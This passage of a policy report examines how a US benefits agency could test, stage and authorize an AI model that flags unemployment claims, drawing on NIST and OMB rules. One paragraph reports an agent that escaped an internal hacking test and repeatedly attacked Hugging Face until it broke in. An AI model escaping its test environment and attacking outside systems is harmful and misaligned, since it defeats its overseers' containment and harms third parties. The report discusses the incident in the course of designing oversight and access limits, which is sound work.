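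A system can also stay within a single overall limit while its harm is concentrated in one group. All 100 permitted wrongful denials could fall on the 16,000 people with valid claims who have held several short jobs, which would be 1 in 160 of them. A later section covers limits for separate groups.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

The rule of three assumes that the test claims are a random sample of the claims the model will handle in service. Agencies often test on old cases they already have. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often do not follow the distribution of real operation, and that collecting enough labeled cases takes a lot of time. If the agency tests on spring claims and a factory closes in November, 3,000 clean results may be very weak evidence of how the model will perform that winter. Caseworkers may also be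 more careful when they know they are being tested.

The test claims must also be independent. A thousand claims from one employer's payroll export may all succeed or fail for the same reason, so they count as far fewer than a thousand independent tests. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same bound to software that detects AI-written text, and warns that documents with a shared author can invalidate it.

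Testers have to be able to recognize failures. If reviewers catch only half of the wrongful denials, finding none in 3,000 claims supports an upper limit of about 2 wrongful denials per 1,000 claims. The results also apply only to the model that was tested, so when the vendor retrains it, somebody has to decide how many of the tests to repeat.

A subtler error occurs when testers calculate the bound every morning and stop on the first day it looks good enough. The chance of a misleadingly good result on any one morning is small, but it adds up over many mornings. Restarting the count after each failure is worse, because even a poor model will eventually produce 3,000 clean results in a row. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and report all of them.

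The other remedy is a method that remains valid however often people check the results. Li and colleagues built one for a slightly different purpose, estimating the chance that the next case will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The classic estimate, from Good (1953), is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of cases. If six kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in 3,000 test claims, the chance that the next claim would reveal a new kind is about 0.2%.

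Li and colleagues replace this estimate with an upper bound that testers can check after every case. The developer picks a threshold and a confidence level, and stops testing when the bound drops below the threshold. On records from real coding agents, the bound was tighter than the one from a simple correction of the older method. They also extend the method to tests whose mix of tasks differs from that in real use, and to AI judges that sometimes mislabel failures.

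This method would help the claims agency decide when to stop looking for failures it hasn't seen. It would not estimate how often a known failure occurs, which takes a separate calculation. It also gives serious failures no extra weight, so the agency would have to define failure narrowly if it cared mainly about denials. Finally, the method depends on claims staying similar from year to year, and a better rule for when to stop can't correct for a change nobody knows about.

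### Starting with fewer claims

An agency that cannot run thousands of tests beforehand can learn while it operates, as long as the system affects few people in the meantime. The least harmful option is to run the model on live claims without showing caseworkers the flags. This delays no claims, and investigators can check how many flagged claims were valid. But the agency learns nothing about how the flags would affect denials, because no caseworker acts on them.

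For a trial with real effects, OMB exempts pilot programs from the minimum practices for high-impact AI on four conditions:

- the pilot is limited in scale and duration;
- the Chief AI Officer has certified it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally;
- when possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed decision;
- the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

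OMB sets no maximum size or length for a pilot. An agency could probably defend a pilot of 3,000 claims as limited, but one of 50,000 would be hard to defend that way. The claims system needs its authorization to operate even during a pilot.

The opt-out is fair to claimants, but it can bias the pilot's results. People who expect trouble with their claims may be the most likely to leave, which would make the model look better than it would if everyone took part. The agency should at least record how many people opted out and whether they differed from those who stayed, for example by having more employers.

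A staged authorization goes further by planning the expansion in advance. The CIO could use the authorization's terms and end date to approve the first stage only, and make each later stage depend on the results of the one before. With the agency's limit of 1 in 1,000, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Claims | Highest rate not ruled out at the start | Wrongful denials at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
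| One office | 3,000 | 1%, after 300 clean tests | 30 |
| One region | 20,000 | 0.1%, after 3,000 clean claims | 20 |
| Whole agency, first year | 100,000 | just under 0.1%, after at most 12 wrongful denials in the region | just under 100 |

If the agency went straight from 300 clean tests to full operation, the corresponding figure would be 1,000 wrongful denials in the first year. The 12 in the last row is the largest number of wrongful denials in 20,000 claims that keeps the 95% upper bound below 1 in 1,000. The CIO can write that limit into the terms before anyone knows the result, which makes it harder to argue afterward that 19 wrongful denials is close enough.

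Authorizing the system in stages has drawbacks. An independent reviewer has to examine every denial that follows a flag, and claimants outside the first office wait longer for any benefits the model brings. The larger danger is that a stage becomes a formality. By the time the regional results arrive, the agency may have moved its caseworkers to other jobs, and returning to the old process will look more expensive than continuing the rollout.

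### Starting with less authority

An agency can also limit what the system does and begin with uses where mistakes are easy to reverse. English advises agencies to move quickly in low-risk areas and more deliberately with things that affect citizens. English's examples of useful early work are summarizing case files, searching institutional knowledge and drafting procurement language. A caseworker can quickly correct a bad summary, but only if they notice the error.

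A mistake that the benefits agency can reverse may still do a claimant lasting harm. The agency can always release a delayed payment later, but a family that has lost its apartment in the meantime cannot get it back with the late payment. The agency might start by using the model only to speed up low-scoring claims. A mistake would then usually cost public money instead of a claimant's, though the agency would have to check that the remaining claims did not wait longer as a result.

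For AI agents, which can act on other systems, the amount of access matters more than the number of cases. In FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* (2026), Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant on AI adoption, proposes three levels based on what a system can reach and change. Applied to the claims agency, they would look something like this:

| Level | What the AI may do | Possible use in the claims agency | Safeguards |
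|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Read approved information and propose an output | Summarize a claim for a caseworker | Ordinary privacy, accuracy and human-review controls |
| Bounded | Take reversible actions in a tightly limited environment | Move a claim between work queues | Short-lived credentials, minimal access, full logs, approval before reaching more important systems |
| Consequential | Alter important records, run code in production or make decisions with legal or financial consequences | Hold a payment | Independent evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring, fast withdrawal of credentials, tested incident plans |

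Tsipursky would also require an "authority statement" for every agent, listing its credentials, its network reach, the data it can use and the actions it can take without human approval. An official would have to approve any increase in the agent's access or authority. The proposal responds partly to an incident in July 2026, when an agent escaped from an internal test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 attacker actions over several days. Many failed, but the agent kept trying until it found a route that worked.

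Limiting a system's access is attractive when nobody knows its failure rate, because the limit caps the damage from failures the testers never thought of. An agent without permission to change bank details cannot change them unless it finds a way around the restriction. Limits also help because people may be too slow to step in. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than responders can react.

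The levels work less well for the claims model, which has no credentials and only returns a score. Its technical access alone would place it at the advisory level, but it belongs at the top level if the surrounding software automatically holds payment on every claim it flags. An authority statement should therefore describe what other software does with the model's output, as well as what the model itself can access.

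The advisory level also depends on a person having time to review each output. If Rojas is right that departments no longer have that time, many systems that agencies label advisory will in practice make the decisions.

### Whether the harm of not deploying counts

All these precautions take time, and the existing process keeps making mistakes while the agency tests the model. Officials disagree about whether the harm from those mistakes should be weighed against the harm from the model.

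The argument for counting the current process's errors when setting a risk tolerance starts with the people those errors harm. Suppose caseworkers now choose which claims to check by instinct, and 300 valid claims are denied each year. If a model would cut that to 100, each year of extra testing leaves 200 more families wrongly denied benefits, and they are no better off because a person made the mistake. The authorization process makes this harm easy to overlook, since a named official has to answer for the model's wrongful denials but nobody has to answer for those that continue without it. An official who counts only the model's errors will refuse authorization too often.

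OMB leans toward this approach by requiring the impact assessment to compare the AI with existing agency processes and to cover the potential impacts "of using or not using AI." A Chief AI Officer may waive a minimum practice if following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall. The Defense Department's 2026 AI strategy, discussed in the next section, puts even more weight on the risks of delay.

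The opposing case is that a tolerance protects particular people, and benefits to others do not compensate them. If the model speeds up payment for 80,000 people with one steady employer, a calculation that combines both groups could approve it even though it wrongly delays payment to 1,600 people with several jobs, who may then miss rent. A person with a sound claim is entitled to the benefit, and the agency does not meet that obligation by paying other claimants faster.

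The evidence for the two harms also tends to be unequal. Testers measure the model's errors, while the program office that wants the model often forecasts its benefits. If the agency subtracts a hopeful forecast from a measured harm, it can justify almost any error rate. The agency also has alternatives to the model besides carrying on as before. Commenting on a 2022 draft of NIST's framework, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked for more guidance on whether to build or deploy AI at all, including how to consider alternatives without AI. The claims agency might get most of the improvement by checking a random sample of claims or redesigning a confusing form.

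The harm of not deploying should count, because ignoring it can leave claimants worse off. A strict limit of 1 wrongful denial in 1,000 claims would block a model that makes 2, even if the current process makes 3. But the agency should measure the harm of not deploying as carefully as it measures the model's errors, in the same units and for the same groups of people. It should also report the two figures separately, because the signatory learns much more from "200 wrongful denials with the model, 300 without it" than from "a net reduction in risk."

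The measurement may be less decisive than either side hopes. If auditors reviewed 3,000 past claims and found 9 wrongful denials, the annual total could plausibly be anywhere from about 140 to 570. A model that wrongly denied 200 claims a year would be a large improvement if the true total were near 570, but it would do more harm than the caseworkers it was meant to help if the total were near 140.

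## Weighing the evidence and deciding in time

Once the benefits agency has set a limit of 1 wrongful denial per 1,000 claims, the CIO can compare the evidence in the authorization package with that limit. In the sixth step of the Risk Management Framework, called Authorize, the CIO reads the package, makes a decision and tells others about it. An official can fail at this step by signing a package that contains nothing about how the model treats claimants, or by leaving a good package unanswered for most of a year.

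### The five tasks of the Authorize step

NIST divides the step into five tasks, R-1 to R-5. The last three were a single task until the 2018 revision. NIST (2021) describes the five tasks in an FAQ. For the claims system, they would go roughly like this.

1. **Authorization package (R-1).** The system owner collects the plans, assessment reports and plans of action, and submits them to the CIO or the CIO's representative.
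2. **Risk analysis and determination (R-2).** The CIO reads the package, questions the people who wrote it if anything is unclear, and determines how large the risk is. The CIO also considers the agency's risk tolerance, the system's dependence on other systems and how much the program needs it.
3. **Risk response (R-3).** The CIO decides which risks the system owner must reduce and which the agency can accept.
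4. **Authorization decision (R-4).** The CIO approves or refuses, and attaches terms and conditions.
5. **Authorization reporting (R-5).** The CIO informs the system owner, the risk executive and other officials, who may need to know about this risk when they decide on their own systems.

The third task lets the CIO bargain. Suppose the agency needs until autumn to fix the fault that leaves departed caseworkers' accounts open for three days. For such cases, NIST suggests compensating controls, which are substitute safeguards that reduce either the chance that a weakness causes harm or the amount of damage it does. Supervisors in the claims office could close each account by hand on the caseworker's last day. The CIO would then accept the smaller risk that a supervisor forgets.

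The package describes the system as it was around the time of the assessment. A payroll database may hardly change while the package waits three months in a queue, but a vendor can retrain a model in that time. The CIO should therefore check that the version in the test report is the version about to go live.

NIST also bars the system owner from serving as the authorizing official, because an owner who approved the system would have a conflict of interest. The director of claims can therefore give both signatures only if somebody else owns the system. OMB has no such rule for the AI signature, so the system owner may give that one.

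### Security evidence for a model

The claims model is open to some attacks that a payroll database is not. A fraud ring could file claims designed to mislead the next version of the model when the vendor trains it on them. It could also submit many variations of a false claim until one gets a low score. OMB warns that a model may reveal sensitive details of the data that went into it, in this case past claimants' files. An assessor would want to know who can add to the training data, whether the system detects repeated, nearly identical claims, and whether anyone has tried to extract claimants' details from the model.

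NIST's general catalog has more than 1,000 controls, and agencies are supposed to choose among them. An overlay is a ready-made adaptation of the catalog for a type of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for several kinds of AI, including generative AI, predictive models and AI agents. The Defense Department published a guide to tailoring cybersecurity controls for AI the same year. The claims model would fall under predictive AI. These overlays can save an assessor from selecting controls from scratch, but they cover security, not the model's effects on claimants.

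Assessors who can use such guidance may be harder to find than the guidance itself. Carroll (2026) argues in *Outpaced*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that very few people understand all of software, current threats, the mission and the authorization process. Assessors already ask cloud services for documents about physical hardware that make no sense for a cloud service. In Carroll's hypothetical military drone project, the assessor has a week or two, does not know AI systems, and asks for some documents that cannot exist because of how the model works. The two sides then spend weeks rewriting paperwork.

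Carroll's evidence is qualitative and mostly military, but a benefits agency could plausibly have the same problem. The CIO approves the assessors' test plan, so can address the problem early by insisting that the team include someone who has tested models before. Carroll would go further and have automated AI systems attack each system continuously, which would spread scarce expertise more widely, but warns that staff may trust such tools too much and that a pooled record of weaknesses would be valuable to an enemy.

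### The AI impact assessment, item by item

Evidence on the model's effects comes mainly from pre-deployment tests and the AI impact assessment, which has seven required items.

| Item | What OMB requires | What the director of claims should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and benefit | The intended purpose and the expected benefit compared with the existing process, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis | Wrongful denials and days of delay, with and without the model |
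| Data and capability | The quality of the data, how the agency or vendor collected and prepared them, and whether they suit the purpose | Which years' files trained the model, and whom investigators checked hardest in those years |
| Potential impacts | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and planned measures against harm | The 2% and 10% false positive rates, and what the agency will do about them |
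| Reassessment | A schedule, plus procedures for significant modifications | Which tests the agency will repeat after the vendor retrains the model |
| Costs | Direct costs and any expected savings | Vendor fees, caseworkers' hours on manual checks, and the cost of appeals |
| Independent review | Results from a reviewer inside the agency who was not involved in development | The reviewer's own comments and a list of what the reviewer saw |
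| Risk acceptance | The signature of the person accepting the risk | A plain statement of the risk above the signature |

An agency could fill in every item and still leave the signatory poorly informed. OMB accepts qualitative analysis for the first item, so an answer such as "faster and more consistent processing" might be enough. The director of claims cannot compare that answer with a limit of 1 in 1,000.

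The data item has a gap that matters more for the claims model. It requires the agency to describe, when applicable, what the data contain about classes protected by federal nondiscrimination law, such as race and sex, but people with several short jobs are not a protected class. The agency could report results by race and sex, find little difference, and never compare claimants by number of employers. Somebody who knows the caseload has to suggest that comparison, and a caseworker might think of it sooner than a data scientist would.

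If the agency counts benefits it no longer pays as savings under the cost item, every wrongful denial makes the model look cheaper. The director should ask for separate figures for savings in staff time and savings in benefits, and for an estimate of how much of the benefits figure the agency owes to people with valid claims.

The independent reviewer is the main protection against this sort of assessment. The reviewer must identify potential concerns or gaps, and the director must see the reviewer's actual comments, not just a summary.

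But OMB's test of independence excludes only people who took part in developing the AI. When a vendor developed the model, everyone in the agency may count as independent, including the manager who picked the vendor and promised savings from the contract. OMB also does not require the reviewer to know statistics or to work outside the signatory's chain of command. The reviewer cannot block the model, and the director does not have to answer the reviewer's comments.

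The Chief AI Officer can fix much of this, because OMB makes that officer responsible for setting up the review process. For the claims model, a sensible rule would bar anyone who bought the model or reports to the director of claims from reviewing it. It would also give the reviewer the test result for each claim, so they could recalculate the false positive rates for any group, and require the director to answer each concern in writing, in a sentence or two. These steps would take little time compared with the months a package can spend in a queue.

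### Testing a model that the vendor will not open

If the vendor treats the model and its training data as trade secrets, the agency has to test the model from outside. For most purposes, sending claims to the service is better than giving the vendor test data, because the agency keeps the correct answers and sees each score itself.

The agency can learn a good deal from outside testing. If investigators have already determined which test claims are sound, the agency can measure the false positive rate overall and for any group it can identify. It can submit the same claim twice to see whether the score changes, and change one detail at a time to look for the cause of a difference between groups.

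Suppose testers take 500 sound claims from people with one employer, and the model flags 10 of them, or 2%. The testers then edit copies of the claims so that the same earnings come from three employers. If the model now flags 50, the number of employers probably explains the whole gap between 2% and 10%. If it flags 15, most of the gap must come from something else that people with several jobs have in common, such as weeks without pay. The edited claims have to be realistic, because a model may give odd scores to a claimant who worked full time for three employers in the same week.

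Without access to the training data, the agency cannot check them for errors or tell whether past investigators' habits shaped them. It may not even know whether its test claims were among the training data. If they were, the model could do well on the test because it was trained on the answers. OMB recommends checking for this and making sure that vendors do not use the test data for training. The simplest precaution is to test on claims that the agency decided after the vendor finished training.

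Handing the test data to the vendor is riskier. The vendor could run a different version from the one it sells, adjust the model until it passes, or make a mistake in reporting the results. The agency can reduce the risk by withholding the correct answers and keeping a second set of claims that the vendor never sees. It also needs to settle the privacy terms before sharing any claims, because they are real people's files unless they were invented.

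The contract can supply some of the information that testing cannot. OMB encourages agencies to document a purchased system's known limitations and the origin of its training data, and to keep testing it in real-world conditions. An agency has more leverage if it asks for these things before signing the contract than if it asks a week before launch, when the vendor may provide only marketing material. If the missing information matters enough, the CIO can refuse to authorize the system until the vendor provides it.

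### Reusing another agency's assessment

Testing everything again is expensive, and OMB tells agencies to reuse assessments of AI performance. In security, reuse is called reciprocity, and it can remove most of the work. According to Carroll, an application built for a platform the government has already authorized can inherit more than 80% of its required controls.

For cloud services, the main source of reusable assessments is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which has each service assessed once against a common standard and shares the results with agencies. FedRAMP 20x, a faster version of the process, relies more on measured security outcomes and less on written descriptions. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity is the first to complete the new process at Class C, roughly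 the old "moderate" level. OpenAI's ChatGPT holds a pilot certification in the same class, and nearly 100 other products, including some from Anthropic, have begun the process.

Even after FedRAMP approves a cloud service, an agency still has to authorize the system that contains it. FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification" so that people do not confuse it with the agency's authorization to operate. FedRAMP (2026) also says agencies should check reported changes in a service against the risk tolerance documented in their own authorizations.

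This is because an authorization covers people and procedures as well as software. Carroll notes that program managers often think an existing authorization lets them use the same software for a new mission. Different staff and procedures usually require a separate authorization. If the claims agency moved its flagging model from unemployment claims to disability claims, the data center's locks would stay the same, but caseworkers would make different decisions about different people.

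Reused evidence is least reliable when it is about effects. Suppose another benefits agency uses the same model, and its false positive rates are also 2% for people with one employer and 10% for people with several. If only 5% of its sound claims come from the second group, its overall rate is 2.4%. The claims agency gets a sixth of its sound claims from that group, so its overall rate is 3.3%. An official who used the other agency's figure would expect about 2,300 wrongly delayed payments a year but get 3,200, even though the original assessment was correct.

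The claims agency could still reuse the other agency's test method, list of failures and results for each group, but it would need to run its own claims through the model and see what its own caseworkers do with the flags. OMB also asks each agency to streamline its own approvals for closely related uses with similar settings and risks. Flagging the same type of claim in two regional offices might qualify, but the chatbot in the same claims system would not.

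Officials often don't reuse an existing authorization even when reuse would be reasonable. Carroll gives three reasons, based on military experience: officials want different controls and paperwork, programs cannot easily find or open each other's authorization packages, and authorizing officials gain little by relying on someone else's work. Carroll proposes that military and intelligence agencies presume an existing authorization adequate for defined classes of systems that meet published critical controls. This is attractive for the security of widely used software, but it would be a bad rule for judging the effects of a claims model, which depend heavily on who files the claims.

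### Approving, attaching terms or refusing

The CIO can now authorize the system, authorize it with terms that limit the risk, or refuse. NIST still counts the second option as an authorization, since terms and conditions can accompany any decision.

An authorization with few special terms makes sense when the evidence already covers the agency's intended use. Special terms are better when the evidence supports a smaller use than the program wants, as 300 clean tests support use in one office but not the whole country. The CIO should refuse when no workable term would make up for the missing evidence. For example, if nobody has tested the model on real claims, a promise of careful monitoring would leave claimants to find the errors. After a refusal, the system owner corrects the deficiencies and resubmits the package, so clear reasons help the owner see what to fix.

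For the claims model, assume that the director of claims has signed the impact assessment and that the assessment is in the package. The CIO's decision for the first office could then fit on one page:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The claims system, including version 3 of the flagging model on the vendor's cloud, may operate on the terms below. |
| Scope | One office and at most 3,000 claims, until June 30. |
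| Evidence | Security and privacy assessments; 300 past claims followed through the whole process without a wrongful denial; the signed impact assessment, with the reviewer's comments. |
| Risk accepted | A wrongful denial rate that could be as high as 1%, or 30 claims; about 96 wrongly delayed payments, half of them to people with several jobs; caseworkers' accounts that may stay open after they leave. |
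| Effects on claimants | The director of claims accepts the 2% and 10% false positive rates for this office only. The CIO has read the assessment and relies on the director's judgment. |
| Terms | The vendor makes no change to the model without the agency's written consent. Supervisors close departing caseworkers' accounts by hand. An independent reviewer examines every denial that follows a flag within five working days. |
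| Stopping point | The system owner turns the flagging off at the fourth wrongful denial. |
| Next stage | A new decision is needed for the region. The CIO will consider it only if the reviewer finds no wrongful denials in the 3,000 claims. |
| Signature | Name of the CIO and date, with a copy to the risk executive. |

The tests leave open the possibility of 30 wrongful denials, but the stopping point should keep the office from reaching that number. Four in 3,000 would already exceed the agency's limit of 1 in 1,000. With one to three, the office could finish its stage, but the region would have to wait for more evidence. The five-day review also helps limit wrongful denials, because a slow reviewer might not find the fourth until there were already ten.

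The page does not require the agency to narrow the gap between the two false positive rates or to tell claimants about the model. People disagree about whether the CIO may add such terms.

### Why decisions take 210 days

According to MeriTalk, Tony Brannum, associate CIO at the Department of Agriculture, said at a conference in March 2026 that federal authorizations take 210 days on average. He said his department had cut this to as little as two months in some cases, partly because of faster FedRAMP approvals.

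The average is hard to interpret. Carroll looked for government-wide data on authorization times and found no consistent measure. Program managers tend to count from the contract award, authorizing officials from the arrival of a complete package, and contractors from the day they learn what the agency wants. The same authorization could therefore be recorded as taking two years, or seven months, or six weeks. Claims of an "ATO in a day" usually come from programs that already have an authorization and have automated much of the work, so they are a poor guide to how long a first authorization will take.

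At the same conference, Nick Polk, who directs cybersecurity at OMB, described the problem as a lack of decisions: "Nobody ever says no, but nobody ever says 'yes.'" Polk wanted officials to give a clear answer early, so that program staff could either start running the system or find out what was wrong and begin again. For the claims agency, a refusal in the third week would be far more useful than one on day 210, after the vendor had finished its work and the program office had reorganized its staff.

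Victoria Yan Pillitteri, who leads cybersecurity work at NIST, said that an agency that finds the authorization process a bottleneck has "become a compliance shop" that tries to do everything on the list. NIST intends agencies to tailor the controls to the mission, and Pillitteri said that an agency with a pressing need could authorize a system very quickly.

That is a fair reading of NIST's guidance, but it does not explain why so many agencies behave this way. Carroll says officials are protecting themselves. An authorizing official who approves a system quickly may take the blame for a breach, but nobody holds the official responsible for the consequences of waiting for another document. Leaving out a control also requires a judgment that the official may later have to defend, while asking for every control does not. If Carroll is right, telling officials to think more about risk will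 not help much unless somebody also asks them about overdue decisions.

Much of the delay may also come before the official sees anything. Carroll cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, some of which took up to 36 months. More than half were delayed while people waited for credentials or portal access. In the armed forces, programs can spend months looking for an official with the right authority and enough time. This has led to "authorizing official shopping," in which programs look for an official who will take them on, preferably one who asks for less. A benefits agency with a single authorizing official avoids the search, but its staff can still spend weeks guessing what the CIO wants to see.

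Waiting can also harm claimants. If caseworkers wrongly deny 300 claims a year and the model would cut this to 100, as assumed earlier, a delay of 210 days would leave about 115 more people wrongly denied, compared with about 33 for a delay of two months. If the forecast is wrong and the model makes more mistakes than the caseworkers, the delay protects people. The CIO cannot know which is true without the tests, so any time saved should come from periods when nobody is testing or reviewing evidence.

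The CIO could save some time by meeting the system owner and the director of claims before the assessment begins. The CIO would tell them which controls matter most, what evidence about claimants the package must contain and what would lead to a refusal. The CIO would also promise an answer within, say, 20 working days of receiving a complete package. Carroll similarly recommends that agencies across the government publish their critical controls and the responsibilities of their authorizing officials.

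### The reform OMB has promised

OMB has talked about relief for some time. Polk had earlier promised to remove burdensome compliance rules, MeriTalk reported. Polk told an audience that officials always say so, but "this time we're actually going to do it." At the March conference, Polk said OMB was considering policy changes and technical solutions and that agencies should expect progress in the coming months. At a later conference in 2026, Polk was still "working on removing the compliance burden," according to MeriTalk.

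OMB does not appear to have reformed the authorization process since. The White House list of memoranda through June 24, 2026 has no title on the subject. The closest is a May memorandum on event logs, which record what happens on an agency's systems. FedScoop's *OMB swaps Biden-era cyber memo for new prioritized logging tactic* describes it as an attempt to cut red tape by having agencies concentrate on the most useful logs. The memorandum may make some systems cheaper to run, but it does not set a deadline for authorizing officials.

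Staff changes may have slowed the work. Polk had described the reform as a joint effort with the federal CIO, but the federal CIO was due to leave government at the end of August, according to *GSA to reinstate FedRAMP director, taps Treasury CIO for 3 roles* (Robles, 2026). In October, the council of federal chief information security officers had a new working group on AI security, according to ExecutiveGov's *Acting Federal CISO Michael Duffy Sets 4 Cyber Priorities* (2026). The group is to develop repeatable approaches to human oversight and risk-based decisions. For now, the claims agency must use the existing process and can speed it up only through its own policies.

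### The Defense Department's case for speed

The Defense Department goes further in its AI strategy of January 2026, which treats authorizations, testing and contracting procedures as possible "blockers" and sets up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in 2026 that such barriers are "now treated as operational risks," as quoted by Carroll.

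The case for this is that soldiers and civilians can die while software waits for approval. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that faulty software had caused a number of civilian deaths, and who said that critical fixes were going unused while they awaited authorization. This is one person's account, but it is plausible. If reviewers consider the danger of changing a system but ignore the danger of leaving it alone, they will hold back repairs.

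But the example supports faster approval of repairs more than it supports waiving the assessment of new AI. Before a repair, somebody already knows the fault and its effects, whereas assessing a new model may be the only way to find its faults before people depend on it.

*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a 2026 article from George Washington University's law school, argues that the strategy trades oversight for speed by letting officials negotiate away oversight that used to be the baseline. The strategy also requires contracts that permit "any lawful use" of an AI product, which leaves the government to manage risks that a vendor might otherwise have limited. And it makes "model objectivity" a main criterion for buying AI without defining the term or telling contracting officers how to check for it.

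The article's best point is that the department is giving officials more discretion while retirements, buyouts and layoffs shrink the acquisition workforce that has to use it. Deciding which safeguards a system can do without takes more expertise than working through a checklist, because it requires understanding what each safeguard was preventing. The article predicts a growing gap between the power to waive rules and the capacity to oversee the results. That forecast is more credible because Carroll, who argues the opposite side, describes a shortage of assessors who understand AI.

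Limiting the board to waiving non-statutory requirements may not preserve the signed authorization. The board cannot waive the duty Congress imposed to reduce risks to an acceptable level, but the signed authorization comes from OMB's circular and NIST's guidance. If the board could waive those, the legal duty would remain, but no named person would answer for it. Whether a department may set aside an OMB circular on its own is a separate legal question.

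A waiver power can come with stricter requirements. When a Chief AI Officer waives a minimum practice for high-impact AI, OMB requires a written determination based on a risk assessment of that system. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify every year that it is still valid and, where the law allows, publish a summary with the reasons. A board that followed the same rules could still act within days, although the military would have to keep many of its summaries secret.

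The Army is trying to speed up authorization by automating part of it. Its Project Gatekeeper went live on October 23, 2026, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026). Vendors can submit code to an Army platform before the Army asks for bids. The platform tests the code against Army standards in an isolated environment and returns results in near-real time. For now, vendors need a Defense Department access card, but the Army plans to open the platform to the wider public through Login.gov, the government's shared sign-on service. It also plans to add leading AI models to strengthen the security tools and help decide which faults to fix first.

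Gabe Chiulli, the acting Army CIO, hopes that a company will be able to log in, submit its code and get a green check mark within minutes. David Wright, chief architect for the Army's Software and Innovation Center, said the aim was "not to lessen the security requirements" but to make the process more accessible and give vendors immediate feedback. This answers part of the law article's objection, because the Army says it is removing the wait and keeping the requirements. An automated check also suits evidence that a machine can assess, such as whether the code contains a known vulnerability.

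Passing the automated tests would show little about the claims model's false positive rates. The tests also would not cover what caseworkers do with the flags, because that happens after the software has passed.

The benefits agency could still borrow the idea of testing before the contract. It could let vendors run their models on a set of invented but realistic claims and see the false positive rate for each group the same day. Vendors with poor results would find out before either side had spent much money. But a vendor that could retest its model every day would eventually tune it to those claims, so the agency would have to withhold a second set for the official test.

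## Whether the authorization can require fairness and transparency

The one-page decision for the first office did not address fairness or transparency, which claimants would probably ask about first. The CIO could have required that the false positive rate for people with several jobs be no more than twice the rate for people with one, and that the agency notify each claimant whose payment the model delays. The rules on authorization do not mention conditions like these, so the CIO has to work out from general wording whether they are allowed.

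Under the current texts, the CIO probably has the legal power to require fairness and transparency as terms of an authorization. The CIO has had no duty to impose such terms since April 2025, and will need other people's knowledge to choose sensible numbers for them.

### The argument that the official has the power

The risk the official accepts includes risk to individuals, and waiting weeks for rent money harms claimants. NIST also has the official consider risk to the agency's mission, functions and reputation. A benefits agency exists to pay valid claims, so a model that wrongly delays 3,200 of them a year is a risk to the mission even if nobody breaks into the database.

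NIST does not list the subjects that the official's terms and conditions may cover. It also lets the official ask for additional information in the authorization package and consider "other relevant information that may affect the authorization decision." The CIO can therefore ask for the AI impact assessment and each group's error rates, and wait to receive them before signing.

OMB's AI policy provides further support, because it requires an agency to stop using a high-impact AI function that does not follow the minimum practices. A CIO who never asks about those practices might therefore authorize something that the agency has to switch off. If the CIO's authorization let the flagging run only while the Chief AI Officer confirms that the practices are in place, that term would add nothing to the agency's obligations, and anyone inside the agency would find it hard to object.

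Other passages in M-25-21 also support making fairness and transparency conditions of authorization. OMB tells agencies to use existing processes for AI governance whenever possible, to avoid adding bureaucracy, and to update their authorization processes for AI as necessary. It describes the minimum practices as an "initial baseline" and encourages agencies to add their own. It also leaves all officials with the authority they already had under other laws and policies.

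Some agencies already tie authorization to OMB's minimum practices. The Office of Personnel Management lets its AI board suspend a system's authorization for noncompliance, and the Department of Health and Human Services counts its authorization process among its ways of enforcing the practices. These examples show only that the agencies believe they can enforce the practices this way. Neither agency has set a limit on the difference in error rates between groups.

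### The argument from the framework's scope

The main objection is that the Risk Management Framework covers only security and privacy risk. NIST describes it as a process for managing "security and privacy risk," and uses the same words to state the purpose of the Authorize step. On this reading, the official considers harm to many possible victims, but only harm that comes from security or privacy risks. A claimant whose payment is late because the model worked exactly as the vendor built it has not suffered a security failure, unlike a claimant whose file leaks.

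NIST's wording is not entirely consistent. In the instruction for the authorization decision, NIST asks whether "the risk from the operation or use of the information system" is acceptable, without mentioning security or privacy. That sentence could support a broader reading of risk, but it is probably shorthand, because the plans and assessment reports that NIST requires in the package all concern security or privacy.

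But even the narrow reading leaves the CIO some room to consider harm to claimants. NIST says that balancing security and privacy against mission and business needs is "paramount" to an acceptable decision, which is why a CIO may accept a weak control in a system that the program badly needs. It would be strange to let the CIO count the good that the system does for claimants but require the CIO to ignore evidence that it harms some of them.

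A more practical objection is that none of the 20 families in NIST's control catalog covers fairness between groups. One family covers transparency, but only in how an agency processes personal information. An assessor who works through the selected controls will therefore never compare the 2% with the 10%, and the CIO will not see that comparison unless they ask for it.

The CIO can still set a term. The earlier decision limited the system to one office and 3,000 claims, which does not come from the catalog either. An agency can also write its own control. NIST says one aim of the 2018 revision was to let organizations select their own controls alongside the standard sets. If the agency wrote a control requiring a comparison of error rates by number of employers, an assessor could test it like any other.

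### The argument from OMB's division of labor

OMB treats accepting AI risk as a separate decision from authorizing the system, and gives that decision to a different official. Its definition of AI risk includes fairness and transparency, so a CIO who sets a limit on the gap between groups is arguably deciding a question that belongs to the director of claims.

The separation also protects the CIO's decision, because the AI acceptance does not supersede the authorization. Suppose the director accepts false positive rates of 2% and 10%, and the CIO then limits the second rate to 4% in the authorization. The director's acceptance does not remove that limit, so the flagging stays off until the model meets it or the CIO changes it.

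When an authorizing official and the senior privacy official cannot agree on how to protect personal information, NIST refers them to Circular A-130 for guidance on resolving the dispute. OMB's M-25-21 has no equivalent guidance for a dispute with the person who accepted the AI risk. The agency head would have to decide, and might well side with the director, who is accountable for paying claims.

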